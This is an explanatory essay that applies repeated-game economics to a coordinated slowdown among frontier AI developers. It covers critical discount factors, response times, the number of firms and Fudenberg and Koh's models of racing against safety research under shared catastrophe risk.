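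The idea that AI companies face a collective action problem is older than the 2026 proposals. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies could cut safety work to gain speed until winning the race was barely worth it. They would end up in about the same positions as if they had all been careful, but with riskier systems. A price war also leaves companies worse off, but it helps their customers, whereas this kind of race can hurt the public too.

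They listed five things that make cooperation more likely:

- high trust that the others will cooperate
- a large shared gain if everyone does
- a small loss for a company that cooperates alone
- a small advantage for one that exploits the others' cooperation
- a large shared loss if nobody cooperates.

These factors can partly substitute for one another. For example, if more loyal customers raised the payoff for slowing down alone in the earlier assurance game from 3 to 5, a firm would need to be only 33% sure that its rival would also slow down, instead of 60%.

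Askell and colleagues assumed that being first gives a company at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledged that this might be wrong, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also pointed out that companies can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. A shared safety standard could bring much of the benefit of lower risk while giving up less market growth than a general slowdown.

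### What the executives say they want

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said "a slightly slower pace" might be good so that society could adapt, but that it would take coordination. Amodei, who expected powerful AI sooner, told him, "I prefer your timelines." When the moderator said Amodei could just slow down, he replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He argued that if the United States stopped selling them advanced chips, only competition between companies like his and Hassabis's would remain, which he was "very confident" they could work out.

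In a separate interview at Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He answered "I think so", according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

Anthropic's conditional offer of 4 June went further because it included terms. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that the company wanted several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped. It also wanted an agreement to specify what would start a pause, what would end it, and who would decide. Anthropic's stated purpose, quoted in Scientific American, was to let "societal structures and alignment research" catch up with the technology (alignment research tries to make AI systems do what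 people intend).

Critics such as Sacks and The American Conservative suspect that the leading companies want to protect their position. A slowdown can do that even in a growing market if its rules cost newcomers more than they cost the leaders. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the June offer came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $1 trillion.

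However, the share sale is weak evidence of a profit motive. Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* argues that the same valuation makes the offer to pause odd. A price of $1 trillion is about 15 times Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of July, so investors would be paying mainly for growth, which a real pause would put at risk. Talking about a pause that may never happen risks much less, and it may make a company look both powerful and responsible.

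### How to tell the motives apart

The terms that executives support would be better evidence of their motives than their statements, since someone who expected a slowdown to raise profits would also say that it was good for the world. A company that mainly wants safety should accept inspections of its own unreleased models, limits on using those models for research, and an end to the slowdown once the safety problem is solved. One that mainly wants profit should prefer limits on expensive training runs, no date or test for ending the limits, and rules that cover small newcomers whose models pose little danger.

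The effect on profits also depends on how developers use the money they save. If a developer postpones a $5 billion training run and spends most of the money on safety research, the delay adds little to its profit. If it keeps the money and raises the price of its existing models at the same time as its rivals, it acts much more like a cartel member.

Share prices could show whether investors expect a slowdown to be profitable. If a credible agreement raised the value of all the leading developers, investors would be expecting higher joint profits or less risk. A fall would suggest that they thought the lost growth outweighed those benefits. Share prices wouldn't show why the companies' leaders wanted a slowdown, but internal forecasts from before the companies made their proposals would be better evidence of that. If a chief executive supported a slowdown after reading that it would cost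 the company billions, it would be hard to argue that the motive was profit.

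## How patient firms must be, and how that rises with their number

When each developer could gain temporarily by defecting, a restraint agreement lasts only if they all care enough about the later consequences. Economists measure this patience with the discount factor, δ, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. At a δ of 0.8, a firm values a dollar of next period's profit at 80 cents and one from the period after at 64 cents.

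### When keeping the agreement pays

The simplest way to enforce an agreement is a grim trigger, in which each firm cooperates until any firm defects and then never cooperates again. Against rivals that follow this strategy, a firm earns *C* in each period while everyone cooperates, *D* in the period when it alone defects, and *N* in every period afterward.

A firm that always keeps the agreement earns *C* + δ*C* + δ²*C* + …, which adds up to *C*/(1 − δ). A firm that defects now earns *D* + δ*N*/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

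*C*/(1 − δ) ≥ *D* + δ*N*/(1 − δ),

and multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the lowest δ at which keeping the agreement is worth at least as much as defecting. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, *D* is 14, *C* is 10 and *N* is 6, so the critical value is 4/8, or 0.5. A developer with a δ of 0.6 values keeping the agreement at 25 and defecting at 23, so it keeps the agreement. A developer with a δ of 0.4 values keeping it at 16.7 and defecting at 18, so it defects.

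In an assurance game, *D* is below *C*, so even the most impatient firm keeps the agreement if it expects the others to. But if *N* is above *C*, no amount of patience can sustain the agreement, because every firm is better off when it collapses. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which tests language models in a simulated AI race, has payoffs of this second kind. In each round, two safe companies earn 1.0 each, two unsafe ones earn 2.0 each, and a company that is unsafe alone earns 2.4. The formula gives a minimum discount factor of 1.4/0.4, or 3.5, but a discount factor can't exceed 1. The companies' only reason to be careful is the risk of a private setback, which grows with unsafe play. Real developers would be in the same position if they gained more from the market growth that racing caused than they lost by racing.

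Developers that are too impatient for a full slowdown may still manage a milder one. In the earlier output cartel, two firms that sell 30 units each have a critical discount factor of (2,025 − 1,800)/(2,025 − 1,600), or 0.53. If they sell 32 each instead, each firm's profit falls only from 1,800 to 1,792, a loss of 4% of its gain from the cartel. The most that a defector can earn falls further, from 2,025 to 1,936, so the critical discount factor drops to 0.43.

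### What the folk theorem does and doesn't promise

A threat works only if the firms would carry it out. They would carry out a threat to return to the race because each firm's best response to a racing rival is to race. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) used this kind of threat to show that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that they all prefer to the equilibrium of the one-shot game.

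The folk theorem, which game theorists knew before anyone published it, goes further. If players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player a higher average payoff than the lowest the others could force on that player. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a version in which players discount the future and make only threats they would carry out. This version always holds for two players, and for more under a technical condition that lets players reward those who carry out a punishment.

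In the prisoner's dilemma, B can't hold A below 6. Patient developers could therefore sustain joint pacing, which pays 10 each, or a lopsided deal in which B always paces and A races every second year, so that A averages 12 and B 6.5. Racing forever is also an equilibrium, however patient they are.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it will happen. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), points out that firms able to sustain a monopoly price may still compete in every period as if it were the last. If δ is above the critical value, developers could sustain a restraint agreement if they reached one. Public pledges and published terms can help them reach one, even without changing anyone's profits, because each developer needs to know what the others expect of it.

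### Why more firms need more patience

Suppose *n* firms sell identical products, and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Under the agreement they share a joint profit of π, so *C* is π/*n*. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes all of π for one period, after which a price war reduces everyone's profit to zero. The critical discount factor is then

(π − π/*n*)/π = 1 − 1/*n*.

As the number of firms *n* grows, each firm gets a smaller share for staying loyal, but a defector still takes the whole market. For one period, defecting doubles a firm's profit if there are two firms and multiplies it by ten if there are ten.

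The effect is weaker when firms compete by choosing how much to sell, because a defector can't stop the others from selling what they have already made. Let *m* be the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the cost of a unit, and suppose the price falls by 1 for each unit sold.

- Under the agreement, the firms together sell the monopoly output of *m*/2, and each earns *C* = *m*²/(4*n*).
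- If one defects, the others' output leaves it a gap of *m*(*n* + 1)/(2*n*). It does best to sell half that number of units, which earns it *D* = *m*²(*n* + 1)²/(16*n*²).
- After the collapse, each earns the ordinary competitive profit of *N* = *m*²/(*n* + 1)².

Putting these into the grim-trigger condition gives a critical value of (*n* + 1)²/((*n* + 1)² + 4*n*). The table uses the same market as the earlier output cartel, where *m* is 120, and adds the critical values for price competition.

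| Firms | *C* | *D* | *N* | Critical δ, quantity competition | Critical δ, price competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,800 | 2,025 | 1,600 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 900 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 720 | 1,296 | 400 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 360 | 1,089 | 119 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

As the number of firms rises from two to ten, each firm's profit from keeping the agreement falls by 80%, while its profit from defecting falls by only 46%. Under price competition, the patience required rises most between two firms and three. If only Anthropic and OpenAI matter at the frontier, as Alberto argues, they could keep an agreement that would fail as soon as Google DeepMind caught up.

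In a winner-takes-most race, a developer that pulls ahead could take business from all its rivals at once, as in price competition. Limited computing power makes the market more like quantity competition, because a developer without spare chips can't serve everyone else's customers. But both formulas assume that a defector loses its advantage once the others respond. Ivaldi and colleagues note that this assumption can fail when customers benefit from using the same product as other people. A short period of undercutting may then tip the market towards one firm and lock its customers in. For a race with a lasting winner, the patience threshold of 1 − 1/*n* is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

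### How quickly the others must respond

A period in these formulas lasts as long as a defector can profit before its rivals respond, which may be a week or two years. Call this response time *T*, measured in years. It includes the detection lag (the time before rivals learn of the defection and can respond) and the time their response takes to have an effect. Let *r* be a firm's yearly discount rate and *h* the yearly rate at which the contest might end. Profit that is *T* years away loses value by a factor of exp(−*rT*), and the contest is still going by then with probability exp(−*hT*), so

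δ = exp(−(*r* + *h*)*T*).

An agreement can therefore survive a response time of at most −ln(δ\*)/(*r* + *h*), where δ\* is the critical discount factor. Suppose *r* is 0.15 and *h* is 0.35. This value of *h* gives the contest about a 30% chance of ending within a year.

| Firms | Longest response time, price competition | Longest response time, quantity competition |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.6 months | 15.3 months |
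| 3 | 9.7 months | 13.4 months |
| 5 | 5.4 months | 10.6 months |
| 10 | 2.5 months | 6.9 months |

If rivals need three months to discover a secret training run and another four to train a competing model, *T* is seven months. Under price competition, three developers could then keep the agreement, but five could not. Doubling *r* + *h* halves every figure in the table. In this example, the belief that the race will end soon weakens the agreement more than ordinary impatience does. If the race had no end in sight and *r* stayed at 0.15, even ten firms would have 8.4 months to respond.

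Buyers sometimes hold fewer, larger auctions so that colluding suppliers can't punish each other quickly. Ivaldi and colleagues describe how the US government bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among their makers. Each supplier then had more to gain from undercutting its rivals, and they had to wait longer for a chance to punish it. Frontier training runs are also large and infrequent, which makes restraint among AI developers harder to sustain.

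Collusion on capacity is also harder when the capacity lasts longer. Ivaldi and colleagues cite an analysis of the paper industry by the economist K.-U. Kühn, who found no scope for such collusion if demand is constant and capacity never wears out. Once a firm has built too much, its rivals can only adapt. But if capacity wears out quickly or demand grows fast, firms must keep building, which gives rivals new chances to retaliate. By this reasoning, developers should find it easier to agree to limit training runs, whose results soon go out of date, than data centres.

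Ivaldi and colleagues nevertheless considered collusion on research "very unlikely", because research is hard to monitor, slow and uncertain in its results. They were writing about tacit collusion, in which firms never discuss their terms. Developers with a written agreement and outside evaluators on site could respond to a breach faster, though they would still need time to train a competing model.

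### When the race may end

When firms know which round is the last, cooperation unravels backwards from that round, but only if each firm is certain that the other is purely calculating. Fudenberg and Maskin observe that experiments and anecdotes suggest people often cooperate in long games with a known end. They credit Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts with an explanation based on slight doubts about what the other player is like.

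Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds, without discounting. A thinks that B will either keep its word until A breaks the agreement or race from the start. A can race throughout, or it can pace until B races or the last round comes, and race from then on. If B keeps its word, starting with restraint earns A 104 instead of 68. If B races from the start, starting with restraint earns A 3 less than racing throughout, because A paces in the first round while B races. A therefore does better to start with restraint if it thinks the chance that B will keep its word is greater than one in thirteen.

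This could give a developer a reason to build a reputation for keeping costly promises, as Anthropic may be doing with its six-week delay. But Fudenberg and Maskin also proved that any outcome the folk theorem allows can be supported by some kind of slight doubt. The theory therefore still doesn't predict whether developers will cooperate unless someone knows what they suspect about each other.

A decisive lead is a harder problem because the developers' own conduct may determine who gets it. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms with a probability ρ in each period that one makes an innovation that drives the other out. The critical discount factor becomes 1/(2(1 − ρ)), which is 0.625 if ρ is 20%. No firm is patient enough if ρ is 50% or more. In their example, a defector is no more likely than its rival to make the innovation. An AI developer that defects by working faster would improve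 its own chances, so it would be even more tempted to defect.

A smaller lead can also weaken the punishment. In Fudenberg and Koh's model (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026), a firm that races in secret keeps its lead even after its rival finds out and starts racing too, because both then advance at the same top speed. Suppose that, under price competition, this lead lets a defector keep a share *k* of the joint profit after the agreement collapses. The critical discount factor δ then rises from 1 − 1/*n* to (1 − 1/*n*)/(1 − *k*). If *k* is 10%, two firms need a δ of 0.56 instead of 0.50, and five need 0.89 instead of 0.80. Ten firms can't sustain the agreement at all, because a defector would still get 10% of the joint profit during the punishment, the same share it gets by staying loyal.

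*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which a lead lasts even longer. The race runs for at least five rounds, then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so it averages nine. Two players compete for 4 in each round, or 36 over an average race, and for a final prize of 100. A safe player moves one step per round and an unsafe one moves 1.5. *Humans Are More Diverse* explains that the prize goes to whoever is ahead at the end, and that players who are level split it. A player that is unsafe for one round while the other is safe gets half a step ahead. If the other punishes this by playing unsafe in every later round, and the first does the same, the lead never closes. Unless there is a setback, the first to defect gets 100 instead of 50. An 80% chance of another round would be more than enough to sustain an ordinary price cartel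 of two firms, but it doesn't help much when punishment can't undo the lead.

### Funding, growth and booms

A company that needs money urgently puts more weight on this quarter's results. If one of five developers discounts the future at 65% a year instead of 15%, its *r* + *h* rises from 0.5 to 1, and the others have 2.7 months to respond to it instead of 5.4. They might keep it in the agreement by giving it more of the market. Ivaldi and colleagues calculate the shares needed for three firms under price competition. If two firms have a δ of 0.8, each needs at least 20% of the joint profit to stay in the agreement. This leaves up to 60% for the third firm, which is enough if its δ is at least 0.4.

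Selling shares to the public, as Anthropic has reportedly filed to do, could make a developer more or less patient. A listed company must report its results every quarter, and its investors may punish a delay. But the sale brings in cash that could let the company survive a slow year. The timing of funding needs also matters. *Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations* (Dal Bó, 2002) showed that collusive profits depend on both the level of the discount factor and how much it fluctuates. A developer that is patient in most years might still defect in a year when it struggles to raise money.

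Market growth should make firms more patient, because future profits are larger than today's. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if the market grows by a fraction *g* each period, firms behave as if their discount factor were (1 + *g*)δ. If profits grow by 35% a year, *r* + *h* effectively falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and five firms competing on price could take up to 13.4 months to respond instead of 5.4. AI revenues have recently grown much faster than that. However, the result assumes a fixed number of firms, and a growing market attracts new ones.

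It also assumes that the market grows equally fast with or without the agreement. Suppose *C* starts at 10 and grows by 20% a year under a slowdown, while *N* starts at 6 and would grow by 50% a year in a race. After three years *C* is 17.3 and *N* would be 20.3, so returning to racing would no longer be a punishment. A slowdown that greatly reduces the industry's growth therefore gets harder to sustain the longer it lasts.

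A temporary boom has the opposite effect from steady growth, because it makes today's profits larger than tomorrow's. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, argued that cartels are weakest when demand is high. The gain from defecting depends on current demand, but the punishment depends on later demand, which is expected to be lower. Suppose demand in each period is equally likely to be 50% above or 50% below its average. Two firms competing on price then need a δ of at least 0.6 to keep the full agreement when demand is high, compared with 0.5 if demand is steady.

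Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, an earlier version of the article, found that cement prices tended to move against the business cycle. Economists had generally believed that price wars happen in recessions, with the cement industry as a standard example. The finding fits Rotemberg and Saloner's theory, but prices could also fall in a boom for other reasons, such as new plants opening.

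For AI developers, a boom might be a research breakthrough that makes the next training run unusually valuable, or a rush of investment they expect to end soon. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, the cartel survives a boom by cutting its price enough to make defection unattractive. Developers could similarly keep everyone in the agreement by temporarily allowing faster progress. But this would relax restraint just after a breakthrough, when safety researchers might most need the extra time.

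## Racing and pacing when a disaster would hit every firm

A cartel member that undercuts the others only has to worry about how they will respond, while an AI developer that races may also cause a disaster that ruins every developer, including itself. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask how large that danger must be before two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

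### A race against safety research

Each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total distance it has covered. Safety, meaning the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Neither firm is in danger while the more capable firm is level with safety or behind it. Once that firm moves ahead, both firms face a hazard, the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs if none has occurred yet. The hazard stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A pause doesn't remove it at once, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

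Until then, a firm with capability *A* and a rival with capability *B* earns exp(α*A* − β*B*), where α is larger than β. If α is 2 and β is 1, a firm that advances by 0.1 while its rival stands still raises its own profit by 22% and lowers its rival's by 10%. If both advance by 0.1, both profits rise by 11%. The model assumes that joint progress makes the firms richer. It also has no development costs, so slowing down saves no money. Both assumptions make restraint look less attractive than it would in an industry where progress is expensive and mostly moves customers between firms.

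Two tied firms that start level with safety can pace by advancing at speed *g*. Their profits then grow at the rate *g*(α − β) without any danger. If they discount the future at rate *r*, pacing forever is worth

*P* = 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))

per unit of initial profit. If both race forever, their profits grow faster but may end at any time, and racing is worth

*R* = 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ).

Here λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise during the race. It is an average of the actual hazard over the whole race, weighted toward the dates that contribute more to the payoff. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, the hazard starts at zero and rises by about 6.4 for each unit that the frontier is ahead of safety, which gives an effective hazard of 0.9.

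### Three ranges of danger

Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β). The right-hand side is the profit growth the two firms give up by slowing from full speed to *g*. A higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, determines whether racing can also be an equilibrium. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. In the table, *r* = 3.

| Effective hazard | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibria |
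|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Both |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing, but not racing |

These results are for strategies that depend only on where the firms and safety stand now, and not on what anyone did before.

At a hazard of 0.3, permanent pacing fails because either firm can secure at least 0.435 by racing, whatever its rival does. The rival can't go faster than full speed, and if it goes slower, the racing firm earns more while the danger stays the same. Fudenberg and Koh also prove that perpetual racing is the only possible outcome if the firms discount the future heavily enough, which with these numbers means an *r* above 4.7. At an *r* of 3, their proof doesn't rule out a temporary slowdown.

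At 0.9, the firms are in an assurance game. Both prefer joint pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. If a tied firm slows down while its rival races, the rival still pushes the frontier ahead of safety just as fast, so the slower firm loses business and is no safer.

At 1.2, a firm with a lead would slow down even if its rival kept racing, because for a while its own models determine the danger. By slowing, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. We don't subtract β this time, because the rival keeps advancing either way. A leader wouldn't race when λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α, so racing from every position is no longer an equilibrium, while pacing still is.

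Fiercer competition for customers doesn't necessarily make pacing harder to sustain. If β rises from 1 to 1.9, each firm's progress takes much more from its rival, and the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.05 while the upper cutoff stays at 1.0. Firms could then sustain pacing when the danger is very low, because they would give up little joint growth, but they could also remain stuck in a race when it is much higher.

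All this assumes that the firms start level with safety. If they are tied but already ahead of it, they must choose between racing and pausing until safety catches up. In the main example, pausing is better if they are less than about 0.65 ahead, a gap that takes 1.3 units of time to close. If they are further ahead, pausing gives up too much growth and leaves them in danger for too long, so they race forever. An agreement that would have worked earlier in a race may therefore fail later, even though the danger has grown.

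### Faster safety work, greater danger and more patience

Faster safety research has two opposing effects. The frontier moves ahead of safety more slowly, so racing becomes less dangerous and λ falls. But the firms also give up less growth by pacing, so both cutoffs fall. Fudenberg and Koh show that the fall in the cutoffs matters more, as long as each further step ahead of safety adds no more to the hazard than the one before. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 in the main example cuts λ from 0.9 to about 0.26, but the cutoffs drop to 0.1 and 0.2. Racing and pacing were both equilibria before the increase, but racing no longer is.

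But faster safety work can't always end the race. If the hazard is mild enough and rises in proportion to the gap, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety work advances almost as fast as a racing firm. With α = 2, β = 1 and *r* = 3, this is true whenever the hazard rises by 4 or less for each unit of the gap.

A greater hazard at every distance favours pacing. Patience favours pacing only if the hazard grows during the race, because patient firms then give more weight to the later, more dangerous stages. Cutting *r* from 3 to 1.5 in the main example raises λ from 0.9 to about 1.26, which is above the upper cutoff. If the hazard were the same at every distance, changing *r* would not affect the cutoffs or λ.

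### When the threat of a race is enough

Fudenberg and Koh then let the firms use a grim trigger, with racing as the punishment. The firms can sustain permanent joint pacing exactly when, at every point along the way, it is worth at least as much to each of them as joint racing. The result holds for many profit functions besides the exponential one, provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α. Otherwise a firm might prefer slowing down to carrying out its threat to race.

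This test is simpler than the critical discount factor, which also had to account for the extra profit a defector earned before its rivals responded. Here a firm immediately sees its rival speed up and responds before the rival has built any lead. If a firm could hide its progress for a while, it would again be tempted to speed up.

Firms can sustain a permanent agreement to pace only if pacing is more profitable than racing both today and at every later point. If both firms expect a breakthrough in three years to make racing more profitable from then on, they can't sustain a permanent agreement now, though they might manage a temporary one.

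Pacing isn't always the most profitable arrangement either. Suppose the hazard is 0.6 whenever the frontier is ahead of safety, *r* is 1.2, and α, β and *g* are still 2, 1 and 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the firms can then earn more by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. This exposes both to disaster, but each firm's profit rises so fast during its turn that it accepts the risk. Developers that can coordinate might therefore choose something more dangerous than pacing.

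### If a firm that stops can't restart

A developer that shuts down its research may lose the teams and equipment it would need to resume. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each of two firms advances at full speed until it stops for good. The danger comes only from developing new technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped. Each firm keeps earning from what it has already built. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, the technological frontier stops between two limits in every equilibrium.

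The upper limit is the level at which a firm would stop if it assumed its rival would stay at that same level. At that point, the proportional gain in profit from one more step no longer exceeds the hazard. If one firm stops there, the assumption holds for its rival, which stops too. Each firm therefore knows that the other will match its stop, and neither has a reason to go further.

The lower limit is the point where a monopolist, meaning a firm whose rival has made no progress, would stop. When the last active firm considers stopping, its rival is level or behind. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces a firm's own proportional gain from advancing, so the last firm has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist.

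In one example, each firm receives a share of a prize that depends on its relative technology. A tied firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.3 because its own technology makes the prize larger, and at a further 0.5 because it wins a larger share. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4 as the frontier advances. The upper limit is therefore ln(0.8/0.2)/0.4, or 3.47, and the lower limit is 1.91. Doubling the starting hazard reduces the limits to 1.73 and 0.94. If the firms always split the prize evenly, both limits would be 1.01, so competition for a larger share more than triples the upper limit.

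The firms may stop together at the upper limit, or one after the other before they reach it. Either way the race ends, but a firm that can't restart can't punish a rival that carries on. With α, β and *r* again at 2, 1 and 3, and a constant hazard of 1.5 while anyone is still developing, each firm would get 0.333 per unit of current profit if both stopped and 0.286 if both raced forever. But once A has stopped, B gets 0.400 by continuing. A can foresee this, so it doesn't stop, and neither does B. If A could restart, it could threaten to resume the race, so a pause that developers can reverse may be easier to sustain than a permanent halt.

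### How much danger it would take

Rough yearly figures show how demanding the first model's conditions are. Suppose joint racing would double both firms' profits every year, which makes α − β about 0.69. If safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm, permanent pacing requires an effective hazard of at least 0.35, or about a 29% chance of disaster in each year of the race. If safety advances at nine-tenths of that speed, the required chance of disaster is about 7%. If profits would instead grow tenfold every year, as Anthropic's revenue did in 2024 and 2025, the required chance when safety advances at half speed rises to 68%.

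These figures probably overstate how much danger is needed, because the model assumes that growth never ends. It also requires firms to discount the future faster than their joint profits would grow in a race. If profits doubled every year, a firm would have to value a dollar of next year's profit at less than 50 cents today. Real growth will slow, which will shrink the reward for racing. Developers might then be able to sustain pacing even if AI were no more dangerous than before.

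Still, common estimates of the risk fall well short of 29% a year. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses 15% for the chance of a catastrophic outcome such as a permanent loss of human control. Over a two-year race, that is about 8% a year. At that level of risk, two firms whose profits would double every year wouldn't pace unless safety was advancing nearly as fast as they were.

They might if a disaster cost them more than their profits. Fudenberg and Koh count only the lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also took the losses of other people into account. Suppose the hazard is constant and a disaster brings each firm an additional loss of *m* times what its future would be worth under pacing. The lower cutoff then becomes

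(1 − *g*)(α − β)/(1 + *m*).

With *m* at 1, pacing starts to beat racing at half the level of danger. In the example with a 15% risk over two years, *m* would have to be at least 3.3 for pacing to beat racing. A company can't lose much more than everything it owns, so a figure that high would have to come from its leaders' concern for their own lives or for other people. Personal stakes can also favour speed. A commenter on the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that someone who hopes advanced AI will cure ageing has a reason to want it soon.

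*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on whether firms race. In its model, the winner takes nearly the whole prize, and a firm that waits faces the same chance of total loss as one that races. The catastrophe therefore lowers the payoffs from racing and waiting equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The same is true in Fudenberg and Koh's model for a firm tied with a rival that will race regardless. The models disagree because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's restraint. Whether greater danger discourages racing therefore depends on whether a developer expects its slowdown to change what its rivals do.

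### Where safety progress comes from

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves at the same speed however the firms behave. In practice, developers do much of the safety research themselves, and a slowdown could free computing power for more of it. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 at any distance above safety, and *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 because one firm pays for extra research. The cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, which removes racing as an equilibrium. But safety research is itself a collective good, so each firm would like the other to pay for it. A slowdown could also hold safety back if researchers needed more advanced models to study.

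Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that safety knowledge depends on both time and the share of computing power used for safety research. In the model, three laboratories race from a system that automates programming for AI research to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the laboratories' research speed to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1%. If they kept racing but each raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to 53.6%.

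Most of these inputs are assumptions. The 75% and the 18 months come from another group's scenario, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories would put half their computing power into research. He also assumed that half of the normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, which makes time more valuable than extra effort. The comparison shows how safety work could fail to replace a slowdown, but not that it would fail.

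Researchers also disagree about how much one firm's restraint achieves. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which firms choose how much to invest in safety. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals only partly match the slowdown, and he notes that they might not slow at all under a different prize structure. A promise like Anthropic's six-week delay could therefore have very different effects depending on how the market divides its rewards.

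### Other firms and the state

Adding a third developer changes little if it can see the others and responds as they do. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* argues that the frontier has an upper limit, and the argument also works for more than two firms. But if the third developer will race whatever happens, it can push the frontier ahead of safety by itself. The other two then lose business by pacing and get no protection from it.

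A government could make the most difference when racing and pacing are both equilibria. It might only need to get the firms to slow down at the same time, because neither would want to speed up again while the other paced. Below the lower cutoff, the firms would return to racing unless the government kept a measure in place that changed their payoffs, such as fines that took away the profit from running ahead of safety.

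### Firms that disagree about the risk

Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms know the hazard and agree on it. If the firms disagreed, the less worried one could set the pace for both. Suppose A believes the effective hazard is 0.3 and B believes it is 0.9, with the other numbers as in the table. A values joint racing at 0.435 and joint pacing at 0.400, so it has no interest in an agreement. B values joint racing at 0.345 and would much prefer that both pace. But B can't make A slow down by threatening to race, because A wants both firms to race. B also gains nothing by slowing alone while the two are tied, so it races too.

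*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows the same thing with a simpler calculation. If nobody builds superintelligent AI, everyone gets 0. A developer that builds it alone gains *W* if it keeps control and loses *D* if it doesn't, and the chance of failure is *p*. Its expected payoff is (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is negative when

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

The race is an assurance game above that level of risk and a prisoner's dilemma below it. The dividing line is 50% if failure is as bad as winning is good, 10% if failure is 9 times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

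Two developers that agree failure would be 9 times as bad as winning is good may therefore still see different games. A developer that puts the risk at 5% expects to gain half of *W* by building alone, while one that puts it at 20% expects to lose as much as *W*. They could also agree on the risk and disagree about how bad failure would be. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have given probabilities of at least 10%, whereas Altman has said only that the risk is "not zero" and Hassabis that it is probably "non-negligible". Altman's and Hassabis's estimates could therefore be above or below 10%, the break-even risk in this example.

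*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also links the structure of the game to people's beliefs. It says that supporters of racing describe a prisoner's dilemma because they rank the outcomes so that racing is each side's best choice. It disputes that ranking, arguing that these supporters overestimate the benefits of winning and that one side's racing makes its opponent more likely to race.

Disagreement is harder to manage with more firms. If each firm has an independent 20% chance of judging the risk too low to justify pacing, the chance that at least one firm does so is 36% with two firms and 67% with five.

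A firm may also be unsure what its rival believes. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, allows for a rival that never stops. The paper calls this rival irrational, but one that sees no danger would behave the same way. The paper's example values are 0.5 for α, 0.25 for β, 1 for the hazard and 0.1 for *r*. With these values, if each firm can see at once whether the other has stopped, a firm should stop first if it thinks there is at least a 5% chance that its rival will follow. This threshold is low because the firm values the future highly, and stopping together makes that future safe. With *r* at 1, the threshold rises to 23%.

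A developer's statements about the risk won't necessarily convince its rivals, because it has a reason to exaggerate the danger if it wants them to pace and to play it down if it wants to race. Tests that a sceptical rival can repeat on its own models should be more persuasive. If the results raised A's estimate of the hazard from 0.3 to 0.6, A would come to prefer joint pacing, even with no change in its market.

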